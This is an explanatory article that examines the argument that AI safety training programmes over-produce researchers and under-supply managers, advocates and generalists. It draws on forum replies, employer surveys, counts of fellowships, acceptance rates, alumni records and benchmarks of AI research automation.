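# "AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers": the argument, the replies and the evidence on non-research roles

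## The post and its argument

"AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers" is an essay that Christopher Clay published on 30 August 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and Clay includes both technical research and governance in it. He argues that almost all the programmes through which people enter the field select and train researchers, while the field has a greater shortage of people who can lead organisations, work in government, speak to the public or start something new.

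Clay wrote the post partly to find collaborators. He had the impression that most leaders of AI safety organisations already agreed with him, but that very few people were thinking about the talent pipeline (the courses, fellowships and first jobs that lead into the field). Those few, he thought, often worked without knowing of each other. He reports that when he described the problem, people almost always asked what he proposed to do about it.

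### The research ladder

An AI safety fellowship is a selective programme, usually lasting a few months, in which experienced mentors train people entering the field. It often leads to a job. MATS, a large research fellowship, runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. Each fellow in the cohort starting in January 2027 will get $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, a research manager and a computing budget. Fellows can then apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply are accepted. The cohort also has a track for founders and "field-builders", who bring talent, money and institutions into the field.

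The usual route into AI safety research starts with an introductory course, followed by a part-time project under a mentor, a selective full-time fellowship and then a junior research job. The forum user CalEA described the stages in more detail in *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* (2026), a post based on rejection letters from some 20 organisations. The lowest level consists of activities that don't require admission, such as reading groups, hackathons and self-study. Structured courses, including those run by the training organisation BlueDot, come next, followed by first research projects at programmes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp. MATS and the fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI are at the top. CalEA concedes that the placing is "somewhat vibes based", and one reader thought it was wild to put SPAR in the same box as ERA, a more competitive fellowship.

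Applicants who skip the earlier programmes mostly fail to get into the later ones. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026), a forum post its author wrote while on a training programme for generalists, says that someone with no other experience has little chance of getting into MATS and should try BlueDot, SPAR and the technical course ARENA first.

Clay had completed the Non-Trivial Fellowship. *Online incubator with mentorship* describes it as a selective online programme for 14- to 19-year-olds, with four weeks of foundations followed by an eight-week summer fellowship. Non-Trivial reports choosing 450 fellows from more than 40,000 applicants in two years, or about one in ninety. After being selected for such a competitive programme, Clay expected the next stage to be attainable, but he spent the following six months "floundering". He read a lot of material from 80,000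 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, thought about which of the world's problems to work on, and repeatedly applied for fellowships without success.

A commenter under Clay's post suspected that he had been aiming too high too soon. The commenter's suggested order was a specialised introductory course, a quick try at the paid fellowships, then the less competitive unpaid programmes, then the paid ones again, probably alongside university studies. The commenter thought it a shame that nobody had made this clear to Clay. Another reader doubted that SPAR was still easy to get into, so even the unpaid programmes may be harder to enter than they look. Clay's six months are therefore decent evidence that the route for researchers was poorly explained. They are weaker evidence of a shortage of managers or advocates, and for that he needs the rest of his argument.

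### Premises and conclusion

Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

1. AI safety is shorter of people for non-research roles, meaning jobs whose main output is not research, than it is of researchers.
2. Most programmes that train entrants train them to do research.
3. So the pool of candidates for the other roles is small, and former researchers fill a disproportionate share of those roles.

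Clay supports the scarcity claim in his first premise with a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism and his own conversations, and he bases the second premise on his count of full-time fellowships. He had done about 30 hours of research by then. He rates his confidence in the scarcity claim as medium and warns that there is "very little data or consensus" on what the field needs. The post thanks 24 people by name for sharing their thoughts, which is a respectable number for a forum post, though people willing to discuss talent pipelines with a stranger are not a random sample of the field. The people he spoke to differed a good deal over which role mattered most, but Clay found strong agreement that recruiting for non-research roles was, for the time being, more important than recruiting more researchers.

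He notes one exception in a footnote, where he reports that a few of the people he spoke to said the field still needs more researchers at the extreme top of the range. This is consistent with his first premise, because a field could badly need a few more exceptional researchers while having little use for hundreds more competent ones. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes impact in technical research as heavy-tailed, with most of it coming from the top few percentiles of researchers, and says it is unclear how much one more researcher of middling ability adds.

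However, the conclusion does not quite follow from the two premises. A civil servant or a newspaper editor could in principle get an AI safety job without going through any programme, and if enough of them did, what the programmes taught would hardly matter. Clay needs a further premise, that the research programmes shape who enters the field, who tries to enter it and whom employers then prefer, and he offers a mechanism for each.

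### How research programmes shape the rest of the field

Clay is least sure about the filter, giving it medium-to-low confidence. Research fellowships accept fewer than one applicant in twenty, so fellows have had to show that they are exceptionally good at research and want a career in it. Once in, they are more motivated to stay in AI safety, and they come to make up a disproportionate share of the people available for any job in the field. Clay worries that those who later move into policy, advocacy or running an organisation are probably using "their secondary skillset", while people better suited to those jobs were never admitted. He thinks it reasonable to imagine that someone at the 94th percentile for research, who just misses a fellowship, could be at the 99th for government or advocacy work.

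Clay's claim that fellows had to prove themselves in the top 5% of researchers does not strictly follow from an acceptance rate below 5%. An acceptance rate only gives the number of places per application. It can be this low whether the applicants are strong or weak, and whether the selectors judge research talent well or badly. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a forum post by the organisers of one such programme, calls rates under 5% very common. The figure is still a rough sign of severe selection on research.

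The filter also affects people who never apply for anything else. Clay argues that if the main openings newcomers see are research fellowships, a fellowship becomes the established marker of success, and people chase it instead of working out their own path. He contrasts the thousands of applications research fellowships attract each year with the tiny fraction of people who send cold emails looking for other kinds of work. Newcomers take a programme's existence as permission, so research looks like the easiest path even though the odds are terrible for most of them. Hiring managers may half-consciously think the same way. Clay holds this with medium confidence.

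*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* reports that people who commit to one type of job become much less likely to leave it, and that many people do not know what a "generalist" is (someone who runs programmes, operations, teams or organisations) or whether they should be one. Both would make such a loop hard to escape. But status may matter less than Clay supposes. Even if nobody attached any prestige to research, people would apply for fellowships more often than they wrote speculative emails about unadvertised jobs, because a fellowship has a web page, a deadline and a stipend. Clay also gives no count of the cold emails, so his contrast is an impression, though a believable one.

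His last mechanism concerns hiring, and again he rates his confidence as medium. Employers in the field look for value alignment, meaning how far a candidate shares the organisation's mission. Researchers gain evidence of this as a normal part of their careers, because a fellowship such as MATS also shows commitment to AI safety. Someone who learned to manage people at a technology company has to show that commitment outside work, for example by pledging a tenth of their income to charity or starting a local group. Clay believes that many employers would still see the former fellow as more committed, even for a job that involves no research.

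A mid-career generalist at an older grantmaking body described an outsider's experience of this in a comment under *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*. The writer had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years but became serious about it only after seeing a well-paid vacancy at the funder Coefficient Giving on LinkedIn. The funder rejected the application for what the writer calls an "obvious lack of field signal", and the writer then took a BlueDot course to acquire some. The writer may have lacked knowledge of the field's ideas and organisations as much as proof of commitment. A research fellowship provides both, so it is hard to tell from a case like this which one the employer wanted.

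### Rejected applicants as "bycatch"

Clay ends with personal reflections that he marks as low confidence. He says that AI safety fellowships together receive more applications each year than there are people working in the field. Most applicants are rejected, and forum users call them "bycatch", after the fish that a trawler catches and throws back.

The word "bycatch" was already in use. In an earlier forum post, *Don't be bycatch*, DirectedEvolution argued that effective altruism fishes for big donors and highly effective workers and catches smaller fish in the process. These people write blog posts and apply for jobs and grants, but nothing happens, until reading about the subject reminds them of their own inadequacy. DirectedEvolution advises them to start with small, obvious projects and to aim for twenty years of steady growth over instant success. One commenter replied that it would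 be better to address the fisherman. *Announcing On Underutilization* describes the problem more drily, saying that many people with a strong interest in a cause cannot do effective work on it as soon as they had hoped.

Clay sides with the commenter. It seems "crazy" to him that so neglected a field does not try to use as much talent as possible, though he allows that selective programmes for non-researchers might not solve the problem. One person he raised this with replied that there is not enough space for everyone and that the rest can always earn to give, meaning take a well-paid job and donate part of the salary. Clay's comparison overstates the waste somewhat, because a determined applicant can submit many applications, as he did himself for six months. In a forum comment that summer, he said he was choosing between a post on non-technical roles and one on the "other 95%" who fail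 to get jobs in the field, and that the second excited him more.

### Selecting for one skill and hiring for another

The following calculation illustrates how much a field that also needs managers could lose by filtering candidates for research skill. The numbers are assumed, since Clay offers no measurements of research or management skill.

Suppose that research skill and management skill are normally distributed, with a correlation of *r* between them, and that a programme admits the top 5% for research. The cut-off is then 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and the people above it average 0.103 / 0.05 = 2.06 standard deviations, where 0.103 is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. Their expected management skill is *r* × 2.06. The last column of the table gives the share of the best 1% of managers, the people an employer would most like to find, who miss the research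 cut-off.

| How the programme selects | Average management skill of those admitted (standard deviations) | Percentile of that average | Share of the top 1% of managers it turns away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% for research, *r* = 0.3 | 0.62 | 73rd | about 81% |
| Top 5% for research, *r* = 0.7 | 1.44 | 93rd | about 39% |
| Top 5% for management | 2.06 | 98th | none |

If the correlation is weak, the typical fellow is a somewhat better manager than most people, but four in five of the best managers are not fellows. Even if it is strong, well over a third of the best managers are not fellows. Gregory Lewis explains the general pattern in *Why the tails come apart* (2015). When a second factor also matters, few people are extreme on the first, and such a small group is unlikely to include anyone who is also extreme on the second. For example, professional basketball players are very tall,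 but thousands of American men are taller than the average professional and do not play in the league.

Something similar happens in ordinary companies. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, found that firms promoted their best salespeople over candidates whose other observable traits better predicted success as a manager. The data covered 214 firms, and sales by the new managers' subordinates tended to fall, according to *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018), a summary from NBER, the American economics institute that issued the working paper. Benson and colleagues leave open whether the firms were mistaken, because the prospect of promotion may motivate salespeople enough to justify some bad managers.

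The table understates how well an employer could do by hiring from the research route, because it describes the average fellow and employers can be selective. At a correlation of 0.3, the tenth of fellows who are best at management would still average about the 99th percentile. An employer who can identify them and persuade them to give up research will get good managers. But there are few of them, and some will be the same exceptional researchers whom a few of Clay's contacts wanted more of.

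The example also assumes that a programme can measure management skill at entry, but many applicants are students who have never managed anyone. If selectors can observe only research skill, choosing on it is still better than choosing at random, just as the man of 6'11" is still a better bet than the man of 6'4" by the reasoning in *Why the tails come apart*.

The other assumption, that research knowledge doesn't help a manager, matters more. It is plausible for someone who runs events or an office, but much less so for someone who must decide which experiments a team should drop. If a job draws equally on both skills, the two ways of selecting give exactly equal results, whatever the correlation, because each group's strength in one skill matches the other group's strength in the other. Clay's filter does the most damage in advocacy, operations and government work, where performance depends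 almost entirely on a manager's or campaigner's talents, and the least in the management of researchers.

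## What surveys and interviews say is scarce

Clay's main evidence of scarcity is Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, which surveyed 25 people who attended the forum, a meeting for leaders of organisations connected with effective altruism. As part of a half-hour questionnaire on money, hiring and strategy, they rated skills from 1 to 7 by how valuable it would be to recruit for them over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged highest, at 6.8, and philosophical training lowest, at 3.0. Management and media experience tended to rate well, and many technical skills rated lower.

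Clay's argument requires roughly this order. Respondents disagreed a lot about most skills but less about leadership, policy expertise and operations, so the top of the ranking probably doesn't depend on two or three enthusiastic respondents.

However, the question was about the whole effective altruism movement, which also works on global health, farm animals and pandemics. The same respondents thought that only about 27% of the movement's money should go to AI, so someone who gave media skills a 7 may have had another cause in mind, such as factory farming. The organisers had also chosen attendees with a focus on branding and funding, and had invited some of them because they worked in communications or fundraising, so the group was likely to value communicators. Rethink Priorities warns readers against giving the results too much weight, and several respondents said they might have answered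 differently with more time.

Ratings of value don't quite measure scarcity either. The survey came closer when it asked how much money would compensate an organisation for hiring its second-choice candidate instead of its first. The average was $88,737 for a junior job and $455,278 for a senior one. Respondents put the cost of leaving the job empty at $272,222 and $1.45 million respectively. The loss from hiring the second choice is therefore about a third of the value of filling the job in both cases, so the larger senior figure may only mean that senior jobs matter more, not that good senior candidates are rarer. The question didn't separate researchers from managers, and some respondents found it too hard to answer well.

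Clay also read the ranking loosely when he wrote that all of the seven most sought-after skills were "related to management or communications". A commenter with long experience of hiring replied that leadership and strategy, and government and policy expertise, are "emphatically not" either. The commenter added that people already put a lot of effort into a pipeline for policy. Nobody has built one for leadership and strategy, mostly because, in the commenter's view, nobody inside or outside effective altruism knows how to do it well.

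Although this objection is about labels, it weakens the argument. If nobody can teach strategy in a three-month fellowship, the lack of such a fellowship is poor evidence that the field has neglected strategists. The objection does less to undermine the bottom of the ranking. Another forum user, discussing the same survey, pointed out that general research skills, forecasting and software development were among the least valued. This user knew of tens or hundreds of people they would be keen to hire as researchers, but had much more trouble finding anyone who could work out a strategy for a research area and carry it through alone.

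*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material, says it is unclear how far the forum's ranking applies to AI safety. The reviewer found no systematic data on whether the field lacks leaders, and no solid evidence that it has too few founders. Most published material on employers' needs comes from a few people and organisations, above all MATS.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

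MATS has a reason to ask employers what they want, since it trains the people they hire. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews for MATS with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The interviews lasted between half an hour and two hours. They sorted the people employers wanted into three types. Connectors create new research agendas by linking theory and experiment. Iterators run experiments quickly on existing agendas. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at managing people and projects or communicating, which makes everyone around them more productive.

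Demand for each type depended on the employer:

| Type of organisation (2024) | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

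The difference between the second and third rows comes from how these organisations grow. A typical small one starts with a single Connector who has an idea and needs people to test it. It has little need for a second Connector, and the founders can usually handle the management themselves. At around 20 staff they no longer can, and the organisation needs someone to run projects and look after people. That person doesn't have to be especially quick at experiments. As many organisations in a field grow, the field will therefore need more managers, even if nothing else about it changes.

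Clay could cite the third row, though an Amplifier isn't quite the non-researcher he has in mind. yams and colleagues also doubted that AI safety needed to train Amplifiers at all. Good managers and communicators are plentiful in the wider economy, and organisations had often successfully hired people with little previous exposure to the field. But too few were arriving from outside, and too few technical staff were moving into management. They suggested either recruiting harder among professionals or teaching soft skills to people who already cared about AI safety, and only the second would need a new kind of training programme.

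Several employers looking for an Amplifier said that, in their experience, people with research vision and taste tended to be less willing to compromise. These employers preferred candidates with strong soft skills and some familiarity with AI safety. If the pattern holds generally, Clay's filter for research is worse for management than the earlier calculation suggested, because that calculation assumed that research and management skill go together at least weakly. But it may not hold generally, since an organisation that hires people for being outstanding at either skill will see a trade-off among its staff even if the two are unrelated in the population.

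### The shortage of supervisors

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He calls the result "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", and he spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work.

He found that the main bottleneck in technical organisations was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, even if there is money for more salaries. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. As a result, many talented junior researchers aren't hired. Some of the larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't get the posts approved internally.

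Taken literally, this contradicts Clay. These employers most lacked experienced researchers, and they still strongly preferred Iterators for current technical work. But it also supports his complaint about the programmes. If a lack of supervision limits growth, a fellowship that produces another hundred promising juniors mostly adds to the number waiting for supervision.

The missing supervisors may not all need to be researchers, either. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* describes research management as a substantial bottleneck and adds that a great research manager often need not be a great researcher. Project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job well if they have some familiarity with the research. If so, the shortage MATS found is partly the one Clay described, but only partly, because someone with research judgement still has to decide which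 experiments to drop.

Demand for Amplifiers was rising too, especially for people who could run projects across organisations or turn technical work into policy. The old preference for Iterators has begun to weaken because organisations have grown and AI coding agents have made research engineering easier, according to the introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director.

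On policy, the MATS interviews support Clay fairly directly. Employers met many candidates with strong technical skills who didn't understand how government works, including which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch and how regulations are made. They thought people learned much of this only through internships and mentors in government. The commenter who said policy already has a pipeline may still be right, since a pipeline can produce people who have written a lot about government but haven't worked in it.

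The leading AI companies mostly have their existing engineers build safety measures into products, because those engineers know the company's systems and the work requires years of experience with large codebases. Clay never claimed a shortage of engineers, so this doesn't count against him, but it means that outside programmes of any kind have little influence over one important group of safety jobs.

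A reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up and was told that MATS had not formally checked, and that the three types still seemed sound, though the emphasis was shifting. That is a modest record for forecasts that people use to choose careers, and the 2024 interviewees had themselves disagreed about future needs.

### Vacancies for generalists

The strongest claim of a shortage outside research came in April 2026 from Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, which runs a workspace in California for people in the field. Their post draws on two years of running talent programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. The leaders consistently said the hardest jobs to fill were outside research. They needed generalists, founders, communications specialists, chiefs of staff and senior operations people who knew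 a field such as cybersecurity or policy.

According to the post's rough estimates, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A vacancy outside research may attract hundreds of applicants, but often only zero to five meet the basic requirements of commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence.

That ratio comes from experience and anecdote rather than a proper sample, so it doesn't settle the matter. Kairos and Constellation don't name the organisations, because they hadn't asked permission to disclose the results of recent hiring. According to a footnote, most of the vacancies outside research required more knowledge of the field than an introductory course provides, which excludes much of the work that keeps an organisation running. The post says that employers can usually hire experienced outsiders for finance, law and human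 resources, so the shortage it describes is limited to programme managers, recruiters and others who make judgement calls about AI safety.

The two organisations also had a stake in the answer, because the post announced a new training programme for generalists. That doesn't make the numbers wrong. People who run talent programmes hear about failed hiring rounds that nobody else hears about, and someone who believed in the shortage would naturally try to fix it. The organisations say that generalists are the tighter constraint at present, but they don't claim that a generalist does more good than a researcher. Like Clay's contacts, they make an exception for the best researchers, and expect smaller returns mainly from those outside the top tenth.

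Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili had nearly finished their own study when the post came out. Both were experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety, and they acknowledge that this inclined them to see a gap. They approached about 20 organisations and heard back from twelve. Their first results, also from 2026, are based on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response. Most participants worked in field-building or governance.

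One of them matched candidates with employers and reported that about half the roles they matched in a year were close to operations. Linnik and Ismaili treat this as support for the shortage because the matchmaker sees many organisations at once. The figure shows demand, but it can't show that the demand goes unmet, since it counts only roles that were matched. If operations candidates were easy to find, the matchmaker might have placed more of them.

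A leader at a small, established research organisation told Linnik and Ismaili that hiring generalists was not among its main problems. Its most recent difficulty in operations had ended when someone recommended a suitable person. This is only one case, but it counts against the idea of a shortage across the whole field. Linnik and Ismaili suggest that referrals may hide the problem, because each organisation notices it when somebody leaves, finds a replacement through friends and then forgets about it. They may well be right, in which case the shortage would trouble some employers for only a few months at a time, but candidates without the right contacts would have lasting difficulty getting hired.

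On seniority, their interviews agree more closely with the MATS study than with Clay. Several participants thought there was probably no lack of keen junior generalists. They were short of senior people with years of experience in operations, management, communications or policy, preferably gained outside AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly reports that candidates for senior operations jobs are mostly committed juniors or experienced people without much commitment to the mission.

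So seniority may predict scarcity better than whether a role is in research. Employers in both groups describe plenty of willing beginners and too few people who can be left in charge. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources overlap. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on the MATS interviews and lists Linnik, Ismaili and Kidd among those who gave feedback. Still, employers at technical organisations and field-building charities have no particular reason to invent the same complaint.

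### Will AI automate research first?

Kairos and Constellation also think it plausible that AI will automate AI safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. If so, they argue, a field that trains thousands of researchers is preparing them for jobs that may soon disappear, while organisers and negotiators will be useful for longer.

MATS's interviewees expected a less drastic change. They thought that within two to five years organisations would need fewer juniors for technical work, and that "research taste" would become more valuable. This is the ability to pick promising directions, scope a project sensibly and decide what to do next without constant guidance. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI tools than juniors, who tended to accept poor code without noticing. On this view, automation worsens the shortage of senior people but still leaves good researchers with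 plenty of work.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of that ability. It gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research and asked them only to design experiments and interpret the results. The same separate coding model always wrote the programs, ran them on a single processor and returned the results. The model under test kept proposing experiments until it had used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours had passed. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem was used as the standard.

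The test measures how efficiently each side used its computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn took the final score of whichever attempt did worse, and compared how much computing the human and the model had each needed to reach it:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as a human's. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Teichman conducted his interviews in the last quarter of 2025, so his interviewees made their forecasts before nearly all of this improvement.

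They were therefore too confident about at least one part of research taste. On problems with a clear score, the best human experts no longer choose the next experiment more efficiently than the best AI. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, did less well when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise.

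The test doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on, which was the first thing MATS's interviewees meant by taste. It also produced little originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' solutions by how new they were, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The human solutions didn't contain any new components either.

The research group Epoch AI tested originality by asking AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments worth thousands of dollars of computing, and the best agent achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Discovering a technique is much closer to what a Connector does,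 and the agents were bad at it. The test covered only one technique, though, and the models that had never seen it were older than Opus 5.5.

Together, the two tests suggest that the Iterator's work will be automated before the Connector's. For now, they support Kairos and Constellation's view of most junior research jobs and the MATS interviewees' view of choosing problems.

The comparison also needs evidence about non-research jobs, and here the argument is weaker. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on a collection of Epoch AI staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, which offers little reassurance to communications officers. Much of a junior generalist's week consists of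 drafting, scheduling and summarising, which AI does at least as readily as it designs experiments. Persuading an official who disagrees and taking responsibility for a team are more likely to remain human work, but none of these three tests measured either.

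## What programme counts and alumni records show

Clay's second premise, that most training programmes produce researchers, is easier to check than his claim about scarcity, because programmes have websites and many of their alumni have LinkedIn profiles. In August 2025 he knew of over 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, and as far as he was aware only three were for people who didn't want to do research. Kairos and Constellation found a similar pattern in April 2026. They counted 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and seven other programmes with about 300 fellows.

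Of the seven programmes, Tarbell trains journalists, Frame trains communicators, and Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab help people found organisations. Pathfinder supports the organisers of university groups, Horizon prepares people for policy jobs in the US, and Talos prepares them for policy jobs in the EU. The research list includes MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and AI Safety Camp. The rise from three to seven probably reflects a broader definition more than new programmes, because Clay counted only full-time fellowships, and running a university group as a student is not really one.

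### Where policy programmes belong

Kairos and Constellation split policy programmes between research and non-research categories. GovAI and IAPS, whose fellows mostly do research on policy, are on the research list, but Horizon and Talos are not. Clay makes the same distinction in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, his later study of fellowship alumni. He describes GovAI and IAPS as mainly research programmes and says that Talos and Tarbell prioritise getting people into jobs. Treating policy as a single field would put all the policy programmes in one category.

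| Count | Research programmes | Other programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Clay, full-time only (2025) | more than 17 | 3 |
| Kairos and Constellation (2026) | 20 | 7 |
| The same list, with GovAI and IAPS moved out of research | 18 | 9 |
| The same list, with Horizon and Talos moved into research | 22 | 5 |

Research programmes outnumber the rest by at least two to one in every row. Policy makes a bigger difference when one counts people instead of programmes. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the published material on hiring needs in 2026, identified 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work. Her best guess was that the number of people finishing them each year is in the mid-hundreds. If 400 of these people are in Kairos and Constellation's research total, counting them as non-research instead would raise the non-research total from 300 fellows to 700, or from about an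 eighth of all fellows to more than a quarter.

Whether they belong there depends on what one thinks the field lacks. Clay wanted people who would deal directly with politicians, and three months of writing a policy paper only partly prepares someone for that.

CalEA's grid of programmes in *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants*, updated in September 2026, has a separate column for policy. At the level of first mentored projects, it lists nine technical programmes, eight in policy and five for generalists and communicators. These counts understate the skew towards technical work because they ignore programme size. One of the nine technical entries is SPAR, and Kairos (2026), which runs it, expected to accept well over 500 people in the latest round alone. The top level of the generalist column is mostly incubators for new organisations, along with an entry that begins "Real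 jobs".

### From a skew to a shortage

Three hundred people out of a total of 2,300 to 2,800 is 11% to 13%. Kairos and Constellation also estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety, against a few thousand researchers. If that means 300 and 3,000, non-researchers are about 9% of the workforce, so the programmes train the two groups in roughly the same proportions as the field employs them. The counts don't show whether the field has about the right mix of staff or already has too few managers and advocates, in which case training in these proportions would maintain the shortage.

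The 300 figure probably overstates the supply of generalists. Pathfinder now supports over 100 organisers a semester, and Kairos and Constellation say that the vast majority of its fellows still intend to become researchers. Taking 100 people out of the 300 would lower the share to between 7% and 9%. Kairos and Constellation estimate that Pathfinder and a few field-building places at Constellation's Astra fellowship lead to only 5 to 10 field-building generalists being hired a year.

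Showing a shortage takes data on vacancies as well as on the people who could fill them. The closest thing to a vacancy count for generalists comes from Uladzislau Linnik's job search. Between 12 August and 17 September 2025, he went through three job boards and a newsletter and found 25 generalist jobs in AI safety that matched his skills. That is about five a week, or 250 a year, which is close to the number of non-research fellows. But Linnik was looking for work that suited someone who had run operations at small companies, while many of the fellows are students, journalists or policy people. Nobody seems to have made the same count for research jobs.

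Linnik also applied to four of the six generalist programmes he could find, and one accepted him. He then looked for voluntary work instead, and in a month found three advertised openings in organisation-building. All three were for someone to take charge of a project that had no owner. His experience is what one would expect if there were too few places for generalists to start, though it is only one person's search.

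Even a thorough count of vacancies wouldn't show which roles are hard to fill, because a job filled in a fortnight counts the same as one that stays open for a year. In the discussion under *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, suggested measuring how long vacancies for each type of role stay open, how often employers re-advertise them and how many people apply per hire. She also suggested asking hiring managers why a search failed. If non-research jobs stayed open much longer than research jobs of the same seniority, Clay would have the evidence he lacks.

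### What "non-technical" means in the headcount

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time staff in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The 2022 version had 300 and 100. These figures seem at first to contradict Clay, since it is hard to see how anyone has neglected non-technical work if it already employs nearly half the field and has grown faster than technical work.

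Most of the non-technical staff may well be researchers too. The table behind the estimate gives a category for each organisation. Of the 489 non-technical staff, 223 work at governance organisations, 181 at research or forecasting organisations and only 79 at advocacy organisations. The governance figure includes 40 people at GovAI and 50 at the EU's AI Office. Kairos and Constellation count GovAI's fellowship as research, while the AI Office staff presumably do work other than research.

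The table also sorts people by employer, whatever their job, so neither total measures how many people do non-research work. The technical total includes a combined 38 staff at MATS and Constellation, which run programmes and office space, so their recruiters and event managers count as technical. A historian at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence would count as non-technical.

The numbers are rough, each an "intuitive guess" from team pages, LinkedIn and published output. One reader pointed out that past revisions had consistently been upward and calculated that the technical total might be too low by 50% to 100%. Doubling it would give 1,200 people, still well short of the few thousand researchers in Kairos and Constellation's post, though that figure includes policy researchers. Żurek wanted somebody to publish a reasonably reliable headcount for 2026 that covered operators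 and advocates as well as researchers.

### Acceptance rates

According to Clay, none of the three non-research fellowships accepted more than 2% of applicants, while research fellowships accepted less than 5%. This fits awkwardly with his idea that newcomers pursue research for its status, because one might then expect the other programmes to struggle for applicants, and they were harder to get into. There was evidently no lack of applicants, although with only three programmes even modest interest would produce low acceptance rates, and some people apply for everything.

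A low acceptance rate can mean too few places or too few suitable applicants, and the two call for different remedies. Żurek found that many fellowships, including at least a few in policy, accepted fewer people than they had room for, apparently because selectors ran out of applicants they wanted. Employers say they have a similar problem filling generalist vacancies.

MATS has become much more selective. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment by Ryan Kidd under *AI safety undervalues founders*. The 2025 rate is about 7% if one counts only applicants who completed every stage, so roughly four in ten did not finish the application process.

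These figures weaken Clay's claim that many of the people now running organisations or working in policy had to prove they were in the top 5% of researchers. People who got into MATS in summer 2022 only had to be in the top third of applicants. If selecting so heavily for research ability is distorting the field's leadership, most of the damage is still to come.

Kidd's evidence that fellows have improved consists of mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test. A commenter replied that the median fellow had got worse, and that by the end of the programme half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed, but he would bet that fellows now spend far more time on machine-learning experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than they did three years earlier. He considers this a good thing, but it is less obviously good for fellows who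 later want to run an organisation, because employers hope former fellows will bring knowledge of the field's strategy.

Competition for places is also growing at the less exclusive programmes. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It has somewhat over 500 places, so it accepts perhaps one applicant in ten, which supports the reader who doubted that SPAR was still easy to get into. Kairos says that many of the extra applications are weak, but that the number of strong ones has also risen.

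### Where fellows end up

Clay's alumni study covers 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had attended or were attending one of nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. He checked whether each person had done another fellowship before or after. The table gives the results for five of the nine.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did an earlier fellowship | Did a later fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
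| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay was surprised that so few fellows had done an earlier fellowship. This suggests that most fellows come from outside the usual sequence of programmes, in which case the research path is more open than it looks to someone who has just been rejected. The true share with an earlier fellowship is probably higher, since, as Clay notes, people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. The share with a later fellowship is probably too low as well, because some people in the data hadn't finished their first one.

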